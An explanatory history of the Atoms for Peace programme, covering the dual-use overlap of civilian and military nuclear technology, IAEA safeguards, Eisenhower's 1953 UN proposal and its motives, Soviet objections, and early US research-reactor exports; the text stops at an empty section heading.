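# Atoms for Peace and the spread of dual-use nuclear technology

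## Why civilian and military nuclear technology overlap

Atoms for Peace was a United States policy of sharing civilian nuclear technology with other countries. President Dwight Eisenhower announced it at the United Nations in December 1953. Over the following decades, the United States, its allies and the Soviet Union exported research reactors, reactor fuel and training to dozens of countries. Most recipients used them for physics, medicine and engineering. Several also used them in weapons programmes, most openly India, which set off a nuclear explosion in 1974. Scholars still disagree about how much the policy contributed to proliferation (the spread of nuclear weapons, or the ability to make them, to more states).

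Nuclear technology is dual-use, meaning that it serves both civilian and military purposes. Civilian and weapon programmes need many of the same materials, plants and specialists. Seven months after the bombing of Hiroshima, a board of advisers to the US State Department described peaceful and military development as "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent" in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946).

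### Fission and the two routes to fissile material

Reactors and bombs both get their energy from fission. When the nucleus of certain heavy atoms absorbs a neutron, it usually splits into two smaller nuclei and releases two or three more neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. Fission releases about a hundred million times as much energy per atom as a typical chemical reaction, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2022* (2022). A reactor keeps the chain reaction at a steady rate, while in a bomb it multiplies within a tiny fraction of a second. Material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction is called fissile material, which in practice means highly enriched uranium and plutonium.

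Civilian and military nuclear technology both begin with natural uranium, which is a mixture of two isotopes, variants of the element with the same chemistry and slightly different masses. Only 0.7% of it is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The rest is uranium-238.

One route to fissile material is enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235. Uranium-235 behaves almost identically to uranium-238, so separating them is difficult and expensive, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* treats this step as the main barrier to a uranium bomb. No physical boundary separates enrichment for fuel from enrichment for bombs. Power stations typically use fuel containing 3 to 5% uranium-235, and uranium enriched to 20% or more counts as highly enriched uranium (HEU). The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) gives 20% as the lowest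 concentration generally thought practicable for weapons, though weapon makers usually go above 90%.

The other route uses a reactor, where the otherwise useless uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and becomes plutonium. The plutonium stays in the used fuel, among intensely radioactive by-products, until a reprocessing plant separates it chemically. US scientists developed reprocessing for the wartime bomb programme, and some of the plutonium went into the Nagasaki bomb. Civilian uses came later, prompted by a fear of uranium shortages that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calls unfounded. Hickey (2021) pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that every country that now has nuclear weapons has separated plutonium for them. The plutonium can also come from a civilian reactor. Weapon designers prefer a purer grade than power stations leave in their fuel, but SIPRI classes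 the power-station grade as usable even in a first-generation design. It also considers every state that operates a reactor or an enrichment plant to have some capability to make weapon material.

### Safeguards and the significant quantity

Safeguards are accounting and inspections intended to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries them out. Governments founded it in 1957 both to promote civilian nuclear technology and to safeguard it. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, in force since 1970, members without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. Inspectors are most effective at checking what a state has declared. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) recounts the discovery, after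 the Gulf War of 1991, that Iraq had run a large covert weapon programme, partly next door to research that the IAEA was inspecting.

To decide how often to inspect, the IAEA measures nuclear material in significant quantities. A significant quantity is the approximate amount for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". The IAEA sets it at 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to less than 20%.

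These amounts allow for losses in processing, so a bomb can require less. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kilograms of plutonium. If the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, on a budget that Moore already considers too small. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) estimates that the world held about 570 metric tons of separated plutonium (some 71,000 significant quantities) and about 1,240 metric tons of HEU at the start of 2025.

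### What makes a research reactor useful for weapons

Research reactors produce neutrons for experiments, medical isotopes and training, not electricity. By Hickey's count, about 220 were operating in 53 countries in 2021. They differ enormously as sources of plutonium.

Engineers rate reactors by their heat output in megawatts. Since each fission releases both heat and neutrons, this rating also indicates how many neutrons are available to make plutonium. A reactor that runs on natural uranium yields roughly one gram of plutonium for each megawatt sustained for one day. Milan's *Arithmetic of power and plutonium* quotes this rule of thumb from the physicists Richard Garwin and Georges Charpak. Their example is the first reactor at Hanford, the US wartime plutonium site, which had a power of 250 megawatts and produced about 100 kilograms a year.

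By the same rule, a 40-megawatt reactor running 300 days a year would make 12 kilograms of plutonium. Real output tends to be lower when fuel stays in the core for years, because some of the new plutonium also fissions. For the 40-megawatt reactor Iran was building near Arak, Hickey gives 11 kilograms a year and *A Conversion Proposal for Iran's IR-40 Reactor with Reduced Plutonium Production* (2015) gives 7 to 9.

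Reactors that run on enriched fuel make much less plutonium than the rule for natural-uranium reactors predicts. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235, so nearly every neutron not needed to sustain the chain reaction ends up making plutonium. At an enrichment just under 20%, the ratio is about four to one. Ahmad, von Hippel and colleagues, in *A Win-Win Solution for Iran's Arak Reactor*, calculated that a 20-megawatt reactor using such fuel and cooled by ordinary water would make 0.7 kilograms of plutonium a year, compared with 6 kilograms under the natural-uranium rule.

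The fuel a reactor can use depends on its moderator, the substance that slows neutrons so that they split uranium-235 more readily. Ordinary water slows neutrons well but absorbs too many for natural uranium to sustain a chain reaction. Graphite and heavy water, which contains deuterium in place of ordinary hydrogen, absorb far fewer. A country with a heavy-water reactor can therefore fuel it with natural uranium, which needs no enrichment plant and yields the most plutonium. India, Israel and Pakistan have made plutonium for weapons in heavy-water reactors.

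A 1991 dispute over Algeria centered on a reactor's power and fuel, which affect how much plutonium it can produce. US officials discovered that China was building a heavy-water reactor there and guessed from satellite images that its power might reach 50 megawatts. At that power, it would have produced 10 to 13 kilograms of plutonium a year using natural uranium. China replied that the reactor would run at 15 megawatts on uranium enriched to 3%, and the US estimate fell to slightly under 1 kilogram. Algeria's commitment to IAEA safeguards settled the dispute.

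The most common export under Atoms for Peace was the pool reactor, which looked quite different from a heavy-water reactor. Its core sits at the bottom of a deep tank of ordinary water, which cools the core, slows the neutrons and shields the staff. The United States supplied a 5-megawatt pool reactor to Tehran. The table compares a reactor of that kind with Iran's original design for the Arak reactor. The pool reactor's output is scaled down, in proportion to power, from Ahmad and colleagues' figure for a 20-megawatt reactor.

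| | Pool reactor, 5 megawatts | Heavy-water reactor, 40 megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel | Uranium enriched to 19.75% | Natural uranium |
| Moderator | Ordinary water | Heavy water |
| Uranium-238 atoms per uranium-235 atom | About 4 | About 140 |
| Plutonium made per year | About 0.18 kg | 7 to 11 kg |
| Time to make 8 kg | About 45 years | 9 to 14 months |

India's CIRUS reactor, a 40-megawatt heavy-water design, averaged about one bomb's worth of plutonium a year over its working life. A reactor is not enough by itself, since the owner also needs a reprocessing plant with heavy shielding and remote handling to extract the plutonium. *Safeguards at research reactors* (Zuccaro-Labellarte and Fagerholm, 1996) reports that no research reactor below about 25 megawatts can make a significant quantity of plutonium in a year, and that the IAEA examines the larger ones separately for this risk.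 About ten of these larger reactors were under safeguards at the time.

Even a small reactor can be dangerous because of its fuel. Many pool reactors ran on highly enriched uranium (HEU), and fresh HEU fuel can be used in a weapon without further enrichment or years of irradiation. Zuccaro-Labellarte and Fagerholm counted about 20 safeguarded research reactors that were using more than a significant quantity of directly usable material. The 5-megawatt reactor that the United States gave Israel uses uranium enriched to 93%.

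A research reactor can be good for research without being good at producing plutonium. Ahmad and colleagues found that Iran's Arak reactor could supply as many neutrons for isotopes and experiments at 10 megawatts, using fuel enriched to 5%, as it would at 40 megawatts on natural uranium. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran accepted a version of this idea, with half the original power and fuel enriched to no more than 3.67%. This cut the expected plutonium from 11 kilograms a year to about 1.2. Iran's atomic energy spokesman later called the new design more efficient for research. So, at least with reactors, a supplier can choose how much military potential to export along with the civilian benefit.

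### What a supplier can take back

Nuclear assistance comes in four forms: material, equipment, published information and trained people. Only material can be fully returned. In January 2010, more than a hundred used fuel assemblies from Israel's US-supplied reactor went back to the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Such returns require a willing recipient and a country prepared to take the fuel, which Hickey observes most governments are loath to do.

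Nuclear equipment usually stays where it was installed, but its supplier keeps some control over it by providing fuel and spare parts, and can sometimes persuade the owner to modify it. Between 2001 and 2010, operators converted 20 research reactors from weapon-grade uranium to fuel enriched to 19.75%. A supplier has less control once the owner can turn to another supplier. The United States provided the original highly enriched uranium for Pakistan's first research reactor and later helped convert the reactor to lower-enriched fuel, which China now supplies.

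Technical information cannot be withdrawn once it is published. At a conference in Geneva in 1955, French scientists shared all they knew about extracting plutonium from used fuel, making it available to any government, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* (2021). It is less clear how much such knowledge is worth without the industry, scientists and raw materials to use it. In 1946, the State Department committee that received the report by Barnard and colleagues considered a country that had all three and could build a bomb within five years. The committee estimated that the first theoretical disclosures required by the report's plan might save that country as much as a year.

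Trained people carry practical experience that written documents leave out, and they keep it even if the country that taught them stops admitting students. The Soviet Union began training North Koreans in nuclear matters in the early 1950s, more than a decade before it supplied them with a small research reactor in 1965. North Korea started building its own plutonium-producing reactor in the early 1980s.

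### Secrecy and the failed plans for international control

Before 1953, US law was meant to prevent all four kinds of transfer. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission ownership of the country's fissile material. It classified nearly all information about producing and using that material, for power as well as for bombs, and banned sharing even industrial information with other countries until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. The ban applied even to Britain and Canada, which had been partners in the wartime bomb project. Congress did not relax the law until 1954.

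In the same year as the Act, the US government was also working on a plan to give up its monopoly. Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson chaired the committee responsible, and David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, led the board of consultants whose work became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. The consultants, Barnard and colleagues, first looked for a way to make inspection work but eventually rejected it as the main safeguard. Guarding a single gaseous-diffusion enrichment plant against diversion would take an estimated 300 inspectors, and able scientists would not want the job. Above all, as long as rival nations could lawfully run plants that were a short step from bomb production, each would suspect the others and have reason to cheat first.

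The Acheson-Lilienthal Report divided nuclear activities into "dangerous" and "safe". An activity was dangerous if it solved, or with slight alterations could solve, one of the main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing plutonium or uranium-235 in quantity, or turning these into a weapon. That covered uranium mining, enrichment, plutonium-producing reactors, reprocessing and research on explosives. The report proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own and run all of these. Nations could keep the safe activities, including the use of radioactive tracers in medicine and small, low-power research reactors. Inspectors would no longer have to guess at intentions, because any uranium mine that did not belong to the authority would be a danger signal, whatever its stated purpose.

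The safe category relied on denaturing, which meant mixing fissile material with another isotope to make it unsuitable for bombs. Within a month the State Department was playing down the protection this gave. Its April 1946 press release, reproduced in Sokolski's *Early International Nuclear Controls*, estimated that a country could build the plants to undo denaturing in one to three years. It advised against counting on even a year's delay unless it was reasonably certain that no such plants existed. Barnard and colleagues had already warned that the line between safe and dangerous "will not stay fixed". They had considered small reactors safe in national hands only on the condition that an international body held the mines, enrichment plants and reprocessing plants. Atoms for Peace later sent such reactors abroad without a body of that kind.

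The financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations in June 1946, with additions that made it harder for Moscow to accept. He proposed that violators be punished by majority vote in the Security Council, without a Soviet veto, and that inspectors enter the Soviet Union before the United States disarmed. The Soviet government wanted atomic weapons banned and existing bombs destroyed before inspections began, and the talks ended in deadlock.

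The monopoly that both the Act and the plan assumed did not last. The Soviet Union, with help from spies inside the wartime project, tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, and Britain tested one in October 1952. The 1946 Act had cut the British off from American data and plants, but British scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, the wartime bomb laboratory, had gone home to build a bomb for Britain. When Eisenhower took office in January 1953, the Act was still in force and three countries had the bomb.

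## Eisenhower's 1953 proposal and the motives behind it

Eisenhower also inherited a new report on the arms race. In April 1952, President Truman had appointed a Panel of Consultants on disarmament, chaired by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war. The panel finished its work in January 1953. Its main concern was how many bombs each side would soon have.

This way of thinking went back to NSC 68, an April 1950 strategy paper from the National Security Council, the president's committee on defence and foreign policy. The planners assumed that the Soviet Union would attack only when it could destroy the hundred largest American cities, and with them the industry that had helped win the Second World War. They expected about half of the Soviet bombs to reach their targets, so the Soviet Union would need 200, a number they thought it would have by mid-1954.

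Oppenheimer's panel was less exact, estimating that it might take 600 bombs or 15,000 to ruin the American economy beyond recovery, depending largely on air defences. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, the panel concluded that smaller stockpiles and bomber fleets would protect the United States and the Soviet Union from a decisive surprise attack, even if neither gave up all its bombs. The panel also thought the Soviets would reject any limits that required intrusive inspection, as they had rejected the Baruch Plan.

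### From Operation Candor to the United Nations

The panel urged the next president to be candid with the American public and the Soviets about the arsenals and where the arms race was heading. Some officials disliked the idea. One internal critique, now in ICAAD's collection of declassified papers, warned that people might see a sudden campaign as a gimmick and that other countries might conclude the United States was frightened.

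Eisenhower went ahead anyway and gave the task to C. D. Jackson, a former publisher of *Fortune* who advised him on psychological warfare, the effort to win over opinion at home and abroad. The project became known as Operation Candor, or Project Candor. A press clipping in the CIA's files describes a plan for seven major speeches, which Eisenhower would open in early October by revealing secret information about American and Soviet atomic strength. Jackson's team wrote many drafts, but Jackson and others found them too grim, and Eisenhower delivered none of them.

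In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a 0.4-megaton weapon, about 20 times as powerful as its first bomb. The United States had exploded a 10-megaton hydrogen device the previous November, and the new test showed that the Soviets were making progress towards one of their own.

The idea of an international pool of fissile material came soon afterwards. In a later letter, which the Eisenhower Foundation's *C. D. Jackson Explains the Origins and Development* summarizes, Jackson said that Eisenhower had proposed it in an August memorandum to Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. The State Department's *Policy of the United States With Respect to Atomic Energy* suggests a slightly later date, since it places a memorandum to Strauss from Robert Cutler, the president's national security adviser, between documents of 9 and 14 September.

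Strauss answered on 17 September. According to the Eisenhower Foundation's *Atomic Energy Commission Memorandum to President Eisenhower on Soviet Thermonuclear Capabilities (1953)*, he thought the idea deserved further study but was impractical for the moment, because the United States knew too little about Soviet stockpiles and production.

Two weeks later the pool was still not in the speech. Jackson's note to Eisenhower of 2 October, the White House's *Briefing memo for Saturday's "Candor" breakfast* (1953), shows that the draft at that point ended with a proposal that Soviet and Allied forces withdraw from Germany. Jackson considered this too weak. He thought the speech needed "a tremendous lift for the world", and he set three tests for any new proposal. The Soviets should be able to accept it if they were at all reasonable, their acceptance must not seriously weaken the West, and if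 they refused or stalled, people everywhere should be able to see that Moscow bore the moral blame for the arms race and possibly for war.

The pool met all three criteria. The speech had reached its fifth draft by 28 November, and in early December Eisenhower took the plan to a meeting with British and French leaders in Bermuda, where Winston Churchill and his science adviser, Lord Cherwell, heard about it. Eisenhower then flew to New York and addressed the UN General Assembly on 8 December.

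Eisenhower began by warning that the American arsenal already had many times the explosive power of everything used in the Second World War, that the Soviets now also knew how to build atomic weapons, and that even a vast superiority in weapons could not prevent terrible damage from a surprise attack. He then proposed that the governments "principally involved", which had to include the Soviet Union, contribute natural uranium and fissile material from their stockpiles to a new International Atomic Energy Agency under the United Nations. The agency would store and guard the material and allocate it to peaceful uses in medicine, agriculture and, above all, electricity.

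The State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations* (1956), a confidential draft, lists four aims that Eisenhower set for the agency: to encourage research into peaceful uses, begin to reduce the destructive power of the world's atomic stockpiles, show that the great powers cared about more than armaments, and open a new channel for talks. Eisenhower conceded that the first contributions would be small, but governments could begin without first agreeing on a worldwide inspection system. He did not mention safeguards, though the *History* interprets his speech as implying a need for them.

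### The arithmetic of the pool

The pool appealed to American planners because the United States had far more fissile material than the Soviet Union. Krige, in *Atoms for Peace, Scientific Internationalism and Scientific Intelligence*, quotes a suggestion by Eisenhower's aides that each side contribute an amount that the United States could spare but that would be "difficult for the Soviets to match".

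Suppose the United States had 1,000 kilograms of fissile material and the Soviet Union had 200, and each gave up 100. The United States would have 900 kilograms left and the Soviet Union 100, so the American lead would grow from five to one to nine to one. Equal contributions always increase the relative lead of the side that started with more. The State Department kept to equal contributions when it worked out the details. *Implementation of President's Proposals on Peaceful Uses of Atomic Energy* (Meyers, 1954) records that officials agreed in February 1954 that Moscow should match the American donation in value, though it could give different kinds of fissile material.

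A single contribution, however, would only delay the Soviet buildup. If Soviet plants in this example made 100 kilograms a year, they would replace the loss in twelve months. To keep the Soviet stock below the level needed for a knockout, the pool would have to keep absorbing material as fast as Soviet plants produced it. The United States would also need to know the Soviet production rate, and its lack of this knowledge had troubled Strauss in September.

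Another weakness Strauss pointed out was that a hydrogen bomb needs only a fraction of the fissile material that fission bombs of the same total power would use. Once the Soviets had perfected one, a much smaller stockpile would be enough for a knockout blow, and the pool would delay it very little. Strauss did find a way to protect the pool from seizure. The agency could dilute the material in so much liquid that a thief would need a supertanker full of it to make one bomb.

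Robert Bowie, director of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, analysed the proposed pool less than three weeks after the speech. In *Atomic Control Plan*, Bowie (1953) noted that governments could set up the pool without stopping or even inspecting the production of fissile material, and that the pool might hold "only a very small part" of what they made and stored. To that extent, he wrote, the plan would not reduce the danger from continued production.

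The amounts the United States later offered did not hold back its own weapons programme. By Krige's figures, its contribution rose from 100 kilograms to 40,000. If all of this were uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, it would equal 4 significant quantities at first and 1,600 in the end. Meanwhile, the American arsenal grew from 841 weapons in 1952 to 18,638 in 1960.

### Arms control or propaganda

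Historians disagree about how seriously to take the arms-control aim. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center treats the pool as an attempt to keep the Soviet stockpile below the knockout level. It cites a 1980 article by Thomas Soapes, *A Cold Warrior Seeks Peace*, which reports that Eisenhower and his staff called the plan "Baruch by the backdoor". Secretary of State John Foster Dulles similarly told Congress in 1956 that the main attraction of the programme, together with a proposed halt to the production of fissile material, was that it would help prevent the Soviets from ever being able to launch "a completely devastating attack".

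Krige calls Atoms for Peace a "polyvalent propaganda exercise" meant to distract attention from Eisenhower's growing reliance on nuclear weapons. He draws on Martin Medhurst, a scholar of rhetoric who analysed the programme as a Cold War campaign. Ira Chernus's 2002 book on the speech likewise emphasizes its use in managing public fear of the bomb while the arms race continued.

The timing of American policy supports them. On 30 October 1953, less than six weeks before the speech, Eisenhower's government adopted NSC 162/2, its basic security policy. Under this policy, the United States would consider nuclear weapons "to be as available for use as other munitions" in the event of war (quoted in Smith, 1953, *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Smith) to the President*).

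The Bravo test, a hydrogen bomb explosion that spread fallout over Marshall Islanders and a Japanese fishing boat, took place on 1 March 1954, almost three months after the speech. Krige misdates it to March 1953 and presents the speech partly as a response to the outcry. Eisenhower's complaint that the test would make the world think "we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers" also dates from 1954. It can help explain why his government promoted the programme so hard afterwards, but not why he proposed it.

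Jackson's memo of October 1953 is better evidence of a propaganda motive, since he wrote it while the speech was still taking shape. It shows that officials decided to give a major speech before they decided what to offer in it, and that they were planning for a Soviet refusal. The State Department's internal history also credits the proposal with countering a successful Soviet campaign to ban nuclear weapons. But Jackson's job was psychological warfare, so he would have judged a proposal by its effect on opinion. Even he wanted one that the Soviets could accept.

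Eisenhower probably hoped that the pool would lead to something larger. He had asked Strauss about it before Jackson set his tests, and one of his announced aims was to reduce stockpiles. But the plan he presented would influence public opinion immediately and could have little effect on either arsenal unless much larger contributions followed.

Once the programme was under way, officials planned its publicity in detail. The Operations Coordinating Board (OCB), which supervised how government agencies carried out national security policy, received a draft plan in January 1955. The staff's *Special Report to the OCB on Information Planning on Nuclear Energy Projects* (1955) recommended releasing news about peaceful uses just before and just after weapons tests would be in the headlines, to "reduce attention to nuclear weapons news items".

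The staff attached a calendar for 1955 with columns for international politics, weapons and peaceful uses. For the spring, they listed a possible open test in Nevada and exhibitions on peaceful uses in Japan, Burma and Thailand. In August, a protest rally in Hiroshima against atomic weapons was due two days before the conference on peaceful uses opened in Geneva. They also tentatively scheduled an Atoms for Peace postage stamp. They advised against releasing news about fallout and other weapons effects around the Afro-Asian Conference in April or meetings of the NATO Council.

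This plan dates from more than a year after the speech, so it is stronger evidence of how officials used Atoms for Peace than of why Eisenhower launched it. According to notes in the ICAAD collection, Eisenhower told a later meeting of the National Security Council that many of the measures under discussion were for "psychological and political advantages". He then asked why the United States could not put a reactor in a merchant ship and send it around the world as an advertisement.

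### Commerce and influence abroad

There is less evidence that commerce prompted the speech. American companies had little interest in nuclear power in 1953. Reactor technology was still a secret government monopoly, the economic prospects were dismal, and General Electric and Westinghouse wanted financial guarantees before they would develop nuclear power. In October, Thomas Murray of the Atomic Energy Commission announced that the government would build a demonstration power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, to encourage the companies.

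About three weeks before the speech, the Commission sent the White House budget office two draft bills, one to let private companies develop nuclear technology and the other to let information flow more freely. These led to the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which also made exports possible. So the government was already preparing to open up the industry. But Krige's account suggests that commercial interests influenced the speech less than the Cold War helped the industry. None of Jackson's three tests concerned markets, and officials who lacked a convincing economic case appealed instead to national prestige and the danger of falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union.

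The wish to influence allies is better documented. On 3 December 1953, five days before the speech, the National Security Council adopted a policy of giving selected allies more military and scientific information about atomic energy, excluding the design and manufacture of weapons. *Disclosure of Atomic Information to Allied Countries* (Lay, 1953) lists what the Council hoped to gain. Better-informed allies would be more willing to stand with the United States in a crisis, which would give it "greater freedom of action to use atomic weapons". They would also keep supplying uranium ore and help the non-communist countries stay ahead of the Soviet bloc in research.

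The Council assumed that much of what it told its allies would leak to the Soviet Union. Its advisers added that information and ideas were harder to control than materials and equipment. They expected information about power reactors to spread so widely that there would soon be little point in protecting it.

Influence and propaganda were hard to separate as motives for courting countries outside the alliances. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center notes that the proposal was so attractive to poorer countries that staying out would do the Soviets serious political damage. In 1954 the United States began offering such countries training and research reactors.

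None of Jackson's tests, Eisenhower's four aims for the agency or the Council's objectives for sharing information included keeping more countries from getting the bomb. American officials worried mainly about the size of the Soviet arsenal. Eisenhower also doubted that nuclear power could be economical, or at least that it would be within a decade, so there seemed to be plenty of time to deal with any plutonium from power stations.

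### Molotov's warning and the American answer

Moscow attacked the speech at first, then agreed to talk. Time's *The Atom* attributed the change to the approval the idea was winning elsewhere. From the start, the Soviet government wanted the talks to also cover its own proposal for an unconditional promise not to use nuclear weapons. Dulles began the exchanges in Washington in January 1954, and on 19 March he gave the Soviet ambassador an outline of the proposed agency.

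The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, handed Dulles a written reply in Geneva on 27 April. Most of it did not address the outline. The Soviet government argued that contributing a small part of existing stocks would not slow the arms race, because production was growing every year. It said the pool would create the appearance of disarmament while leaving every country free to use the bombs it had. Bowie's private assessment of the pool's effect on production was similar.

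The Soviet government also warned in its reply that generating nuclear power could increase the amount of material available for weapons, because a power reactor turns harmless uranium into explosive plutonium as it runs. An agency that helped countries build power stations would therefore add to the world's supply of fissile material, and nothing in the plan limited how much.

*Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper, published similar objections on 29 May, in the first public rejection of the pool. It also accused Washington of preparing an "international atomic energy cartel". The CIA's *Pravda Article on Atomic Pool Proposal* (1954) attributed the article's tone to fear that refusing would lose Moscow support abroad. It predicted a Soviet campaign against all weapons of mass destruction, partly to regain the initiative and partly to distract from the refusal. Both governments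 were evidently competing for foreign support.

Washington answered with an informal note, which Dulles gave Molotov on 1 May, and a formal one on 9 July. It now maintained that the pool had never been meant to control atomic weapons. The purpose was to start cooperating on peaceful uses, which might improve relations enough to make disarmament easier later. It added that a bare promise not to use nuclear weapons could encourage an aggressor who hoped it would delay a nuclear response. The United States would go ahead with other countries if the Soviets stayed out.

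The American denial fits poorly with the speech, in which Eisenhower named reducing stockpiles as one of the agency's aims. A later US assessment, also in the ICAAD collection, refers openly to "the disarmament part of the President's proposal" and admits that the hopes for it had not been fulfilled.

Washington replied in its notes that "ways could be devised" to prevent countries from diverting material from power reactors, but did not explain what they were. It added that some peaceful uses did not involve weapon-grade material at all. Bowie, at the State Department, had already written in December that power stations would spread substantial amounts of fissile material around the world. He thought the risk would depend on the design of the reactors, how easily the country that owned them could remove the material, whether it had plants to process it, and how badly its economy needed the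 electricity.

Bowie's staff later recommended that the new agency run multinational centres for making and processing fuel, so that developing countries would not enrich uranium or separate plutonium themselves. This revived part of the Acheson-Lilienthal plan. But the agency did not yet exist, and only four countries knew how to do the work.

The United States and the Soviet Union moved closer to agreement in the autumn of 1954. In November the United States suggested that experts from both countries study how to prevent diversion from power reactors. The Soviet government agreed on 29 November, remarking that this was the third time it had needed to raise the problem. It also dropped its demand for a ban on using nuclear weapons before it would discuss peaceful cooperation. In October 1955, according to a memo held by the National Security Archive, a group at the Atomic Energy Commission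 was still studying what controls the United States would need before sending fissile material abroad for power reactors.

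## How the United States exported reactors, fuel and training from 1954

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which Eisenhower signed on 30 August, relaxed the earlier ban on nuclear cooperation with other countries. By October 1955, the Atomic Energy Commission had negotiated agreements on research reactors with about two dozen countries, while it was still working out controls for power reactors.

Under section 123 of the Act, the United States had to conclude an agreement for cooperation, which became known as a 123 agreement, with a country before sending it reactor fuel. The recipient had to guarantee that it would not use the material for atomic weapons, for research on them or for any other military purpose, and that it would not pass the material on without authorization. The president had to determine that the agreement posed no unreasonable risk to American security. The agreement then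 went to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in Congress for 30 days, though Congress did not have to vote on it.

### The debate over power reactors

The Act left open what the United States should export. On 10 February 1955, the National Security Council (1955) discussed a draft policy on nuclear power abroad, which included a proposal for American and foreign scientists to build an experimental power reactor together in the United States. Strauss, the Commission's chairman, predicted a "Tower of Babel" and objected to showing foreigners advanced American designs. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought that inviting only a few countries would offend the others, while inviting many would put secrets at risk. Eisenhower was also unimpressed and called the idea one more "gimmick".

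The larger disagreement was over whether to help other countries build power stations at all. Charles Wilson, the secretary of defense, worried about the cost and wanted to drop the idea for the time being. Dulles replied that giving up would be disastrous for foreign policy. The United States had been promising the world nuclear power for more than a year, and he feared the consequences if the offer turned out to be "a dud and a bluff" or if the Soviets got ahead. Strauss explained that advanced countries such as Belgium would pay for their own reactors and get American advice.

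Cutler, the national security adviser, thought it "a cruel deception" to promise cheap nuclear power to countries that lacked the technology to use it. He also pointed out that most American-built reactors abroad would need a subsidy. Eisenhower wanted to push ahead. He answered that a country could train staff during the years it took to build a reactor, and that nuclear power might be economical in the Andes even if it was not in the United States.

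The Council sent the paper back for revision, and Eisenhower approved a new version in March. In the minutes, officials argue about cost, secrecy and prestige. Nobody mentions the plutonium that power reactors would produce, although Molotov had warned Dulles about it less than ten months earlier.

Research reactors came first. The Operations Coordinating Board's staff had advised in January that no country could realistically plan a power station without trained people, and that a research reactor was a good place to train them.

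### From Turkey's agreement to Denmark's reactor

Eisenhower told the Council that he wanted to move quickly with Turkey, a strong ally that was short of electricity. On 3 May 1955 he approved an agreement, which his *Statement by the President on Approving a Proposed Agreement With Turkey* (1955) described as the first under the new Act. The agreement took effect on 10 June. The reactor came much later. Turkey created an atomic energy commission in 1956, and Yarman's *Turkey* dates the research centre near Istanbul, for which the United States provided a pool reactor, to 1961.

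More detailed records survive for Denmark, another early recipient, which never sought a bomb. Many are in a progress report by the Atomic Energy Commission and the State Department for the year to June 1959. James Lay, the executive secretary of the National Security Council, circulated the report in *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*.

Denmark's research agreement took effect on 25 July 1955. Such agreements typically gave the recipient unclassified information on how to design, build and run a reactor, along with a limited amount of enriched uranium. The Danes then chose a 5-megawatt reactor with its core in a closed tank, from the American manufacturer Foster Wheeler, for their research centre at Risø. The estimated cost was $1.4 million.

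Under the original plan of January 1955, Denmark would have paid for reactor construction, tuition and American advisers itself. The Operations Coordinating Board's staff expected research reactors to cost between $100,000 and several million dollars, and assumed that other governments would be eager enough to pay. By mid-1956, however, the United States was offering grants of $350,000 per reactor. Denmark's grant covered a quarter of the estimated cost.

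The United States leased the fuel, so it kept ownership of the uranium. More than three years after the agreement, Denmark received uranium enriched to 90%, containing 6.2 kilograms of uranium-235, in two shipments on 21 November and 3 December 1958.

The last step was inspection. The agreements gave the United States the right to check that recipients were keeping their pledges. In 1959 American officials thought reactors like Denmark's needed no more than periodic visits and audits, and they expected to station inspectors permanently only at complex sites such as reprocessing plants.

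The second *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, which covers the period to October 1960, reports that American safeguards applied to 62 facilities in 23 countries. Inspectors were tracking more than 20,000 kilograms of uranium fuel and 365 tons of heavy water, and their visits had gone ahead "without incident". That assessment came from the agencies running the programme, which had not yet had to inspect many large or complicated plants. That October, officials briefed Eisenhower on how the United States could recover its fuel if a country broke an agreement.

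### The programme in numbers

On 30 June 1959, the United States had 43 agreements in effect with 41 countries and West Berlin. Thirty covered only research, and 13 also covered power. Eighteen of the 43 had taken effect in the summer of 1955, ten in 1956, nine in 1957, five in 1958 and one in the first half of 1959. These figures understate how many agreements took effect early, because some countries, including Japan, had replaced a 1955 research agreement with a later, broader one.

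Reactors followed more slowly. By early 1957, 12 countries had ordered 16 research reactors from American companies. By mid-1959, 17 American-built research reactors were running abroad and 16 more were under construction.

The United States had awarded 19 reactor grants by then, worth $6.65 million in total. It had promised seven of them in the spring of 1958. By the end of that September, it had committed itself to 16 grants but paid only two. Every country received the same amount, so the grants mattered most to the poorer ones. They covered nearly half the estimated cost of South Vietnam's reactor, but only 3.5% of Belgium's.

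Most of the reactors were small. Only three, in Belgium, the Netherlands and Sweden, produced 25 megawatts or more. In 1958 the government also began giving grants for laboratory equipment, which suited countries that were not ready for a reactor. In the first year it approved 15 grants, worth $1.36 million, for 12 countries.

### How the enrichment limit rose

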